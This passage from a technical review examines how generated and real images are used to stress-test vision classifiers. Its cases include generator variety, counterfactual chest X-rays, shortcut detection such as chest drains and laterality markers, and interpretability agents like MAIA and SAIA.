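When the prompts were class names, models trained on images from newer generators tended to be less accurate on real photographs. Accuracy also tended to fall as the generators' GenEval scores rose, so the generators that followed prompts best tended to produce the worst training data. The plots show a downward trend, with considerable scatter between individual generators.

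One of their two main explanations is that generated pictures have poor fine detail. Classifiers that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so had to rely on texture, did much worse when trained on generated pictures than on real ones. The gap was far smaller for classifiers that saw only depth maps, which preserve shapes but remove texture and colour.

The other explanation is a lack of variety, which they measured partly as coverage:

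$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of real pictures with a generated picture nearby}}{\text{number of real pictures}}.$$

"Nearby" refers to distance between CLIP encodings. They also measured density, which is high when generated pictures cluster around real ones. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density but low coverage, meaning they produced convincing pictures of a narrow range of scenes. The newer generators often placed the object in the centre of the frame, against a plain or blurred background.

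Prompting with detailed descriptions instead of class names raised coverage for all generators, especially those that had done badly with class names, and the newer generators then did produce better training data. When the researchers used only 100 descriptions per class and made five pictures from each, results declined most for the generators that depended on descriptions, so the variety in their pictures evidently came from the prompts. Perhaps a generator that learns from thorough captions also learns to leave out whatever a caption doesn't mention.

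### From training data to test coverage

Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not run stress tests, so we can only infer what their results imply for test coverage. Their findings on texture are the least relevant, because poor texture can spoil a training set without making any rare condition rarer. Their finding of low coverage is more relevant, because a stress test can't reveal failures on kinds of scenes that the generator never produces. But their coverage measure reflects ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a condition that appears in one picture out of 10,000 would hardly affect it. A generator with a narrow range of ordinary scenes could also still produce a rare condition occasionally.

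One of their side experiments is closer to a stress test. They trained a classifier on real photographs and ran it on the generated pictures, as the Imagen search does with its plain prompts. Pictures made from class names were comparatively easy to classify, and became easier with newer generators. This fits the low failure rates that Wiles and colleagues measured on Imagen's pictures, and suggests that the problem has grown since 2022.

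A search can get harder as generators improve. As an invented example, suppose a target model fails on 2% of pictures of crayfish in nets. The table gives the number of pictures a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, estimated with the earlier formula.

| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a net when asked | 50% of pictures | 95% of pictures |
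| Shows a net unasked | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pictures needed if the prompt mentions a net | 300 | about 160 |
| Pictures needed if it doesn't | 600,000 | 3 million |

The newer generator nearly halves the work for testers who think to ask for nets, but makes it five times as much for those who don't. In Cazzaniga's clock test, Seedream 5 Pro also followed specific requests accurately but had a strong default otherwise.

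Testers can recover some variety by describing real photographs and using the descriptions as prompts, as Wiles and colleagues did with ImageNet-A. The descriptions can include conditions the tester would never have listed, but only ones somebody has already photographed.

### Prompts that always give the same picture

Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, built a program that looks for prompts on which a generator has a narrow default. For each prompt, the generator makes 15 pictures and a language model writes 15 more specific versions of the text. For "a photo of a nurse", these might vary the nurse's gender or the surroundings. CLIP then measures the similarity $S_{ij}$ between version $i$ and picture $j$, and the program computes

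$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\text{mean of all } S_{ij}}.$$

The first term in the numerator uses the best-matching picture for each version of the text, and the second uses the best-matching text for each picture. $Q$ takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 results. If several versions have no matching picture, the first term and the score are both low, so a low score means a strong bias. The program keeps the five worst of 15 prompts, has the language model write two variations on each, adds five new prompts and repeats.

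Among the four generators in the main comparison, each newer one was more biased than the last, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 through versions 2.1 and 3 to FLUX.1 schnell. FLUX.1 schnell is a compressed model that generates images in very few steps, which may have reduced its variety, but the trend also holds among the three versions of Stable Diffusion.

For one prompt about a dog at play, FLUX.1 schnell put the dog on grass every time. A dog classifier that relied on grass would do well on all of these pictures. But the generators did draw the missing versions when Cohen and colleagues prompted for them. The missing ideas most often concerned the setting, as do many known shortcuts, so the program's output could be a useful list of backgrounds to test.

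People mostly agreed with the program. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the majority did not pick the pictures from its prompts as the less biased set. But the expected variety comes from the language model. If neither the language model nor the generator produces a crayfish in a net, the score does not reflect the omission.

The researchers also found that three versions of Stable Diffusion became more biased when they raised the setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. Adamkiewicz and colleagues set it to 2, but the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5, so a tester who uses the default will probably get even less variety than they measured.

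### Searching the generator's own features

Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, look for neglected attributes inside the generator, without asking a language model what to expect. They make 5,000 pictures from one prompt and record the activity in the generator's middle layers. A sparse autoencoder splits this activity into features, of which they use the 2,048 broadest. Each feature $i$ then gets a score,

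$$s_i = d_i\,(1 - \nu_i),$$

where $\nu_i$ is the share of pictures in which the feature is active. The other factor, $d_i$, is the distance in CLIP's space between the typical picture that activates the feature and the average of all the pictures. The program rescales both to run from 0 to 1, so a high score goes to features that are seldom active and have a distinct meaning. GPT-5.2 looks at the pictures that activate a feature most and names what they share.

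Some of the results would be hard to guess. The method found that SDXL sometimes draws cats and dogs for "a photo of an assistant". It also found a framed portrait of a doctor among the images for a doctor, and a front view with a large plume of smoke among those for a speeding train. An auditor could add such findings to an attribute vocabulary without needing a person or a language model to suggest them.

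These attributes aren't very rare, though. On average, they appeared in 20.5% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of people in various professions, 19.4% of SDXL's, and 11% of FLUX.1 schnell's pictures of a doctor. When 25 people each looked at sets of ten pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average number of pictures per set in which they saw a given attribute ranged from 0.7 for chief executives to 2.6 for sheriffs. The nets that the Imagen search found were hundreds of times rarer in Imagen's plain crayfish pictures.

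RAIGen would probably miss anything that rare. A condition that occurs in one in 10,000 pictures has only a 39% chance of appearing in a set of 5,000, and one or two examples are unlikely to produce a feature of their own. Rare features are also harder to name. When Sreelatha and colleagues ranked features for the doctor prompt by rarity alone, GPT-5.2 found no consistent attribute for 62.5% of the features, compared with 20% when they used the full score. The identified attributes appeared in an average of 8% of pictures with the rarity ranking and 15% with the full score.

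The method also can't find what the generator has never learned. For comparison, Sreelatha and colleagues adapted a tool that uses a language model to propose attributes. Its suggestions included non-binary cashiers, and such concepts appeared in only 2.1% of the pictures of professions. They conclude that the generator doesn't encode these concepts, but the pictures can't establish that because they were made without asking for them. Cohen and colleagues found that generators could often draw what they left out by default.

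RAIGen compares the same attributes in three versions of Stable Diffusion, using 1,000 pictures of doctors from each. Version 1.4 showed very few women or Black doctors, and version 2.1 partly corrected this. But sepia tones, vintage clothing and outdoor settings, which version 1.4 sometimes produced, had almost disappeared in SDXL, where most doctors stood in a clinical office. An auditor who checked only gender and skin colour would have seen some progress and missed these losses. All three versions date from 2023 or earlier, so this doesn't show whether the leading generators of 2026 have the same problem.

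Testers can also sample with Minority Guidance, a 2024 method that steers a generator towards pictures it would rarely produce. With SDXL and the assistant prompt, it raised the share of pictures with animals from 15% to 38%. Sreelatha and colleagues count this as a drawback because animals are irrelevant to a picture of a profession, but a stress test would need only about 40% as many pictures to find a failure caused by an animal. The same increase would make a condition that appears once in 10,000 pictures appear about once in 4,000, which is still rare.

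## Medical imaging classifiers: chosen shifts and a shortcut found without a list

Hospitals store some facts with every X-ray, such as the make of the scanner and the patient's sex, so people who test medical classifiers start with a ready-made list of attributes. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (May 2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use such records to generate X-rays as another scanner would have taken them, then compare the results with real X-rays from that scanner. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee gave their generator no attributes and found that COVID-19 classifiers relied on letters printed on the X-rays. The records allow better measurements, but tests based on them can't find a shortcut that no field describes. For example, the chest drain, one of the best-known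 shortcuts in chest X-rays, is missing from the labels of two major public collections.

### Changing the scanner but not the patient

A classifier that detects pneumonia on X-rays from one manufacturer's machine may do worse on X-rays from another's. Testing this directly requires labelled X-rays from the second machine, which may be scarce, especially for rare diseases. Stammel and colleagues instead generate a version of each existing X-ray that looks as if it came from the second machine.

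They vary two attributes, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. They mention individual hospitals as another possible use but don't test it. Their chest X-rays come from PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 images, and were taken on two makes of scanner, Philips and IDC. They also use mammograms from four scanner models in the EMBED collection, which the classifier sorts into four categories of breast density.

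The generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image $x$ into a set of numbers $z$ and learns to rebuild the image from them. During training it also receives the recorded attributes $a$, so $z$ has less need to store them. To make a counterfactual image, the program encodes the original, replaces $a$ with $a'$ (for example, "Philips" with "IDC") and decodes with the same $z$:

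$$z \sim q(z \mid x, a), \qquad \hat{x} = g(z, a').$$

Keeping $z$ should preserve the patient's anatomy. The method also requires a causal graph, and the researchers assume that scanner and sex each affect the image but not each other.

Each collection had its own generator, trained on images from all the scanners in the experiment, including the one left out of a given classifier's training. Training the generator requires no diagnoses, which saves a lot of labelling, but it requires images from the target scanner. A hospital could use the method for a scanner that has already produced many unlabelled X-rays, but not for a new scanner model from which nobody has collected any.

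### Generated shifts beside real ones

Most of the studies discussed so far check their findings on a few real photographs, if at all. Stammel and colleagues compare every generated shift with a real one. They trained three classifier designs, three times each, on X-rays from one scanner or from patients of one sex, and tested them on X-rays from the other scanner or sex. They selected the real test images so that pneumonia and each age group were as common as in the original test set, because a sicker or older group could otherwise have caused a change in the results. Each generated set matches its real counterpart in size and share of pneumonia cases.

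For comparison, they also applied five simple changes to the original test images: brightness, contrast, gamma (which mainly affects the mid-tones), sharpness and blur. The table shows how far, on average, each test's prediction was from the real change in performance. Performance is average precision for the X-rays and AUC for the mammograms, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Classifier moved to | Error of the best simple change | Error of the counterfactual images |
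|---|---|---|
| X-rays from Philips scanners | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| X-rays from IDC scanners | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| X-rays of men | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| X-rays of women | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The counterfactual images were much closer for Philips and Clearview, somewhat closer for both sexes, and no better or barely better in the other three rows. The middle column makes the simple changes look better than they would in practice, because the best one varies from row to row and a tester wouldn't know in advance which to trust. For IDC, blur did well, but brightness was off by 0.086 and contrast by 0.046. When the researchers changed scanner and sex together, the counterfactual images came closest in all four cases. Some of the remaining error may be chance, since the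 real Philips set contains only 121 X-rays with pneumonia.

The counterfactual images were also better at predicting whether performance would rise or fall. The classifiers got worse with the move to Philips and better with the move to IDC, and the counterfactual images predicted the direction correctly every time. Blurring or brightening an image will seldom reveal that a classifier will improve. The classifiers had also been trained with random blurring and colour changes, so they were already less sensitive to some of the changes the simple tests made.

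Stammel and colleagues recommend the method for comparing classifiers, but the evidence for this use is weaker than it looks. Across the 18 classifiers in the scanner experiment, predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple change. But Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of classifier pairs the test puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, was only 0.49. That means the test ordered 114 of the 153 pairs correctly and 39 incorrectly.

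Suppose that all nine classifiers moved to IDC improved and all nine moved to Philips got worse, as the results suggest. Then the 81 pairs with one classifier from each group are all in the right order, and all 39 mistakes are among the other 72 pairs, where random guessing would produce about 36. The test correctly predicted that Philips would be the harder move, but it was not useful for predicting which classifiers that move would affect least. It did better for recorded sex, where $\tau$ was 0.70 and the same calculation puts at least 49 of the 72 pairs in the right order.

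The researchers limit their claim to shifts that the generator represents. This excludes a scanner missing from its training images, a new disease, and anything that varies between hospitals but doesn't appear in the records they used. They also warn that changing the recorded sex may change things correlated with it, such as how the image was taken, so even a listed attribute can stand in for an unlisted one.

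### Translating between sick and healthy

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many classifiers that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that many of these classifiers were trained on datasets that combined one source that had only COVID-19 patients with another that had none. In such a dataset, any systematic difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

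They rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 COVID-19 images, which others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from ChestX-ray14, a collection from a single American hospital. Their second dataset had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. Classifiers trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images.

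The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, described this as a halving of accuracy. But the team measured AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, so "half" presumably refers to the margin above 0.5. Classifiers trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other dataset, although the team had expected fewer shortcuts in images from a single region. Simpler networks lost as much performance. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so normal-looking lungs in some infected patients were not its only cause.

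A drop like this shows that something is wrong without revealing what. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues used CycleGAN, a type of GAN that translates images from one class into another. One generator, $G$, turns negative X-rays $x$ into positive-looking ones, and another, $F$, turns positive X-rays $y$ into negative-looking ones. As in other GANs, each trains against a second network, here $D_Y$ or $D_X$. The generators learn by minimising

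$$L_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + L_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1,$$

averaged over images. The first two terms reward translations that pass for the other class. The last two require an image to come back unchanged after a translation in both directions, which keeps the translation similar to the original. Nobody tells the generators what separates the classes.

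The translations made the lungs more opaque when they added COVID-19 and clearer when they removed it, which matches what radiologists look for. But they also added or removed arrows, other annotations and laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. They also changed the image borders, where the two sources differed in patient position and X-ray direction. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's answer, also highlighted the laterality markers, along with the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

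### From a visible difference to a shortcut

CycleGAN's generators are trained without the classifier, whereas StylEx's is trained together with its target model. The differences CycleGAN shows are therefore only possible shortcuts. To check them, the researchers gave the translated X-rays to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. This means the classifiers used something the generators had changed. But the generators had also changed the lungs, so the result doesn't show whether the classifiers used the markers or signs of disease.

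The team tested this by editing images by hand. In the published example, they moved the marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one, and the classifier's odds for COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. The reverse swap cut the odds by a factor of about 280. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders up into the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These edits are strong evidence that the classifiers used the markers and the position of the shoulders, but a few examples can't show how often such cues determine the prediction.

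Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues later measured this for a similar classifier in *RadEdit* (2023). Their generator removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays but left the markers and other traces of the source in place. The classifier was right on 99.1% of its ordinary test images but only 5.5% of the 2,774 edited ones. Poor editing can't easily explain the drop, because a classifier trained on positive and negative images from the same source scored 74.4% on ordinary images and 76.0% on edited ones. But Pérez-García and colleagues modelled their experiment on DeGrave's, so they already knew what to preserve.

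The markers weren't a complete surprise in 2020, because another team had already found that pneumonia classifiers could exploit text on X-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues suspected from the start that the two sources differed. But the generators would have shown the markers even to someone who had never heard of the problem, which neither an attribute list nor a table of metadata could do.

Translation can also expose shortcuts that a test at another hospital misses. In both of DeGrave's datasets, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from the others. A classifier that relies on positioning keeps part of its performance when tested on the other dataset, and the tester will mistake that part for an ability to detect the disease. The researchers conclude that less than half of their classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease.

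### Changes that are hard to see or name

CycleGAN produces images, and a person has to find the pattern in them. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, told the Allen School that a classifier may seem to work well on a few X-rays and that problems "only become clear once you look at many images". DeGrave and Janizek were both training as doctors, which presumably helped them tell signs of disease from differences in positioning. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they advise developers to work with clinicians to identify possible confounders.

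A slight difference in image sharpness is harder to name than letters or shoulders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open COVID-19 dataset, differ in both sharpness and contrast. Its networks, each built to detect one suspected kind of shortcut, found nothing in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is reassuring about sharpness and contrast, but those datasets could still contain differences for which nobody had built a detector.

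*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) goes further by using neither metadata nor names. The method measures how much of an X-ray's signal lies in coarse structure and how much in fine detail, then groups X-rays with similar profiles. A classifier's performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes almost twice as much. Neither visible nor demographic differences readily explained the variation. A hospital could use such groups to decide which X-rays need extra checking, but the groups wouldn't identify what to fix.

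A translating generator has two further limits. Like any generator, it can't show a scanner, disease or device that is absent from its training images. Its training also doesn't lead it to change features that are equally common in the two classes it translates between. If a classifier fails whenever a patient has a pacemaker, and pacemakers are as common among the sick as among the healthy, the translations won't add or remove them. The method is therefore suited to finding shortcuts, not weaknesses in general. Copying a dataset's correlations helps with that task, although it made ImageNet* less likely to reveal the empty plates.

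### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A classifier can therefore recognise many cases by detecting the tube, but it will then do worst on patients who have not yet been treated.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut in a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by hand for drains, and the team compared the classifier's results on cases with and without one.

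| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The team reports that 80% of the cases had a drain, which may be too high. If both groups were compared with the same X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax, a share of 80% would imply an overall AUC of about 0.91, not the reported 0.87. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) report drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a pneumothorax in a random sample from the same collection. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the share. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) mentions another team that found the same pattern in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford.

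ChestX-ray14 labels 14 conditions but not drains, so anyone who wants to study drains has to create the labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a network trained to detect them, which found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. CheXpert also lacks drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trains a drain detector that reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and discards all X-rays on which the detector was unsure. Such detectors can supply the missing labels, but only if someone already suspects that drains matter.

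A broader label would help only partly. BRAX, one of the three collections that Xing and colleagues used, has a label for devices. If that label covers every kind of device, a test that varies it could show that a classifier reacts to devices in general, but not that the chest drain is responsible. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that new treatments can make any list of subgroups obsolete.

Suppose a tester can vary only the scanner and the patient's sex. A generator that keeps everything else the same will keep the drain too. A classifier that relies on drains will then give the same answer when the scanner changes, so it will look robust. A better generator makes this false reassurance more convincing, because it preserves the drain more faithfully.

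Relying on metadata can also misidentify the cause of a failure. Several studies had found that classifiers for pneumothorax perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of both, and researchers had looked for an anatomical reason. Olesen and colleagues grouped the X-rays on which a classifier did unusually well or badly and found that the groups differed in how many drains they contained. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The difference in performance was statistically significant on the ordinary test set, but not on one with equal shares of drains in both sexes. Drains probably explain much of the difference, though this result doesn't prove that none remained. A stress test that varied only the recorded fields would have found the difference between men and women but missed the role of drains.

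The same grouping led to a shortcut that the researchers believe was previously unknown. They compared the X-rays on which a classifier for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) performed best and worst, and noticed cables from heart monitors. The researchers, who were not radiologists, labelled 100 X-rays from each group. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the X-rays in the worst group and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% in the worst group and 99% in the best. This pattern would be expected if the classifier treats cables as a sign of disease, but the researchers didn't test whether removing the cables changed its answers.

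An image generator might also have revealed the chest drain shortcut. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE's editing method to remove a pneumothorax, the drain disappeared too, because their generator had learned that the two occur together. They treat this as a defect, and it is one for measurement, because a classifier that relies on drains will correctly predict "no pneumothorax" and pass the test. But anyone who compares the original and edited images can see that the drain is also gone, which shows the cause of the failure that the test missed.

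To measure the failure, Pérez-García and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax and the drain to control which area their generator changed and which it kept. This produced 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the biased collection fell from 93.3% on ordinary test images to 17.9% on the edited ones. Another classifier, which had also learned to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so most of the first classifier's drop probably comes from the shortcut rather than flaws in the editing. The researchers acknowledge that people must first analyse the data and the classifier by hand to predict what might fail, and they suggest automating that step.

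## When people or agents revise the list as they test

Pérez-García and colleagues needed people to work out in advance what might fail. A tester can instead start with a rough idea and use each failure to choose the next test. AdaVision, a 2022 tool, has a person do this with real photographs. MAIA (2024) and SAIA (2025) give the work to an agent, a language model that designs experiments, runs them with software tools and interprets the results. These methods have found failures that were not on anyone's initial list. But a search guided by its earlier results tends to stay near its first findings, and SAIA stops as soon as it finds one explanation that fits.

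### Following failures through real photographs

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) replaces the image generator with LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. A tester using its tool, AdaVision, types a description of the images to try, such as "stop sign". CLIP retrieves the closest matches, the target model processes them, and the tester marks a few of the results as right, wrong or off-topic.

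The next round moves towards the failures. The program draws up to three of the marked pictures at random, giving picture $j$ a weight of

$$1 - y_j s_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the target model was right and −1 if it was wrong, and $s_j$ is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. A confident correct answer gets a weight of 0 and a confident mistake a weight of 2. The program then mixes the CLIP encodings of the chosen pictures with the encoding of the typed phrase and searches again. If the first failures happen to be stop signs half buried in snow, the second round will bring more of them, even though nobody typed "snow".

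In a second loop, GPT-3 suggests new groups by completing templates such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign". The program then gives GPT-3 its earlier answers and the groups that have failed most often so far, which makes its later suggestions resemble those groups. LANCE had no such feedback.

Gao and colleagues had 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field try AdaVision. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a large ImageNet classifier, on bananas and brooms. Another sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on scenes in kitchens and schools. Each person had 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a simpler version that searched only for the typed phrase and made no suggestions.

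The 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with the simpler version. The researchers counted a group as a bug once it had produced 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task. With AdaVision, 28 participants found at least one bug and 12 found two or more. With the simpler version, 16 found at least one and 1 found two or more.

Some of the bugs were shortcuts. ViT-H/14 labelled bananas on a kitchen counter as microwaves when there was no microwave in the picture, and it associated witches' hats with cauldrons. A kitchen is an obvious background to try for a banana, but few auditors testing a broom classifier would have listed witches' hats.

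### Comparison with automatic clustering

The researchers also compared AdaVision with DOMINO, a program that groups a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs and writes a caption for each group. Each method proposed five groups for each of six objects. The researchers then retrieved 50 new pictures for each description and counted how often the classifiers named an object that wasn't there.

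| Source of the pictures | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "a photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet's own test photographs | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| DOMINO, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| DOMINO, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues summarise the advantage as two to three times, and in the table it ranges from 2.2 to 3.9 times. The testers had looked only for ViT-H/14's weaknesses, so the high rate for ResNet-50 shows that the two classifiers share many of them.

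The comparison favours AdaVision in some ways. Its five groups were the ones with the most failures, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six objects. DOMINO also had to form its five groups from very few mistakes, because ViT-H/14 made only about six on ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of each object. Many of DOMINO's captions made no sense or left out the object ("a photo of skiing at sandal"), and the researchers excluded them from the table.

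The failures weren't limited to LAION-5B, however. ViT-H/14 was wrong on 23% of pictures of the same groups from Google Image Search, compared with 27% of further pictures from LAION-5B.

One of DOMINO's captions was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched this caption, so the caption probably omits the cause of the failures. An AdaVision tester would have noticed the low failure rate and tried a different description.

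### What photographs solve and what they don't

Using photographs removes generator bias. Testers can use a photograph of a snowy stop sign even if a generator can't draw one, and if the target model misses the sign, they don't have to check whether the failure also happens in reality.

But photographs from the web have their own recurring patterns, as with Vendrow and colleagues' empty plates. They also make it harder to isolate a cause. Photographs of bananas on kitchen counters differ from other banana photographs in lighting, distance and much else, and no one has the same photograph with only the counter changed.

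Some conditions are missing from LAION-5B, or the search can't find them. The researchers had to leave three of DOMINO's captions out of the comparison, although they made sense, because they found no matching pictures among LAION-5B's five billion. One was "a large banana sitting in the middle of an abandoned building", which a captioning model had written for a real ImageNet photograph. A generator could probably draw that scene easily. Gao and colleagues add that LAION-5B may not suit specialised fields such as medical or satellite imaging, and that CLIP's searches get worse as descriptions become more complicated.

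In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (October 2026) also use photographs but don't adapt their search. They study models that rank pictures by how well they match a search term. Their program captions every picture in a collection, extracts the things the captions mention, and checks which of them are unusually common or rare among the top results. When they searched a collection of faces for "person", Asian women were 19 percentage points more common in the top results of one model, AIMv2, than in the whole collection. Of 15 such findings that they could check on a second collection, 14 showed a difference in the same direction.

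Nobody has to supply a list of suspects, but the captioning model's vocabulary still sets a limit. Parent and colleagues show that a biased captioner shouldn't reverse a finding, because on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in frequency between the top results and the whole collection, $\alpha$ is the chance that the captioner mentions a thing that is in the picture, and $\beta$ is the chance that it mentions the thing when it isn't there. The observed difference has the same sign as $\Delta$ as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. But if the captioner never mentions watermarks, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and so is the observed difference, however much more common watermarks are in the top results. The formula also assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on the top results and on the rest.

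### MAIA: an agent that runs its own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system built mainly to describe what single neurons in a vision model respond to, though it can also look for a classifier's biases. In MAIA, GPT-4V, a language model that accepts pictures, writes short programs that call tools. The tools can fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs that get the highest score from the target model, generate and edit pictures, and run the target model on them. GPT-4V then reads the scores, revises its hypotheses and writes the next program.

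To test MAIA on shortcuts, the researchers trained a small classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed usually shown against its own kind of background. In the test set, the backgrounds were switched, and the classifier got 73.1% right. MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only these got 83.7% right, compared with 75.7% for one that used 22 neurons selected by a standard statistical method from the same biased data. Nobody had told MAIA that the backgrounds were the problem, but this shortcut was easier to spot than most. MAIA could see the top-scoring pictures for each neuron, and when these all had the same background, it tested whether the neuron was responding to the background.

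Rott Shaham and colleagues also had MAIA look for biases in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, ResNet-152. They call this an exploratory experiment that finds only broad categories of failure, and they don't report how many of the suspected biases were real.

The researchers found that MAIA sometimes settled on an answer too early. In one case it generated an underwater picture that scored higher than any of the ImageNet photographs, concluded that the neuron responded to that specific scene, and ran no further tests. Mistakes by MAIA's image generator and editor also led it to wrong conclusions. The researchers say that people still have to supervise it, and warn that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

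### SAIA: checking an explanation before accepting it

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a check to catch early mistakes of this kind. Their agent, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and starts much as MAIA does. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for pictures that should score low. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the pictures and scores and starts another round of experiments. It usually finishes after two to four rounds and can run at most ten.

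The researchers tested it on 130 models with known dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the planted attribute, and lowers the object's score if the attribute is missing. One gives birds lower scores when they aren't on a beach. Others depend on an object's colour or material, or on the age or gender of the person with it.

SAIA's explanations became better at predicting the models' scores with each round. By the end, they predicted scores much better than explanations from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, even when compared with the best explanation from ten such agents. But this measure closely resembles the check that SAIA uses to revise its conclusions, so some improvement is unsurprising. When GPT-4 judged which explanation was closer to the true one, it preferred SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time for strong dependencies, where 50% would mean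 no difference.

Ten more models had two planted attributes each. Five of them gave an object a full score only if both attributes were present, and the other five gave a full score if either one was present.

| Planted dependency | Agent | Both found | One found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | Without revision | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
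| Either attribute enough | Without revision | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Revision helped a great deal when the attributes worked together but hardly at all when either one was enough on its own. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, but this can explain at most one of the five cases, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of them.

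The check itself may be part of the problem. Suppose a model gives benches a high score $h$ if they are wooden or on a beach, and a low score $l$ otherwise. SAIA correctly guesses "beach", and a share $b$ of the comparison pictures happen to show wooden benches. The average difference between the two sets is then

$$h - \bigl(bh + (1-b)l\bigr) = (1-b)(h-l).$$

If 80% of the benches away from the beach are wooden, only a fifth of the true effect remains, and SAIA may reject a correct guess. For this model, SAIA concluded that the detector favoured traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings.

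As in UMO's tests, all the planted attributes have names, and a model similar to CLIP detected most of them from a written description. SAIA's instructions also list settings, demographics, lighting and camera angle as things to consider, and give white dogs and surfboards on beaches as examples of biases. Many of the planted attributes were colours, settings, ages or genders.

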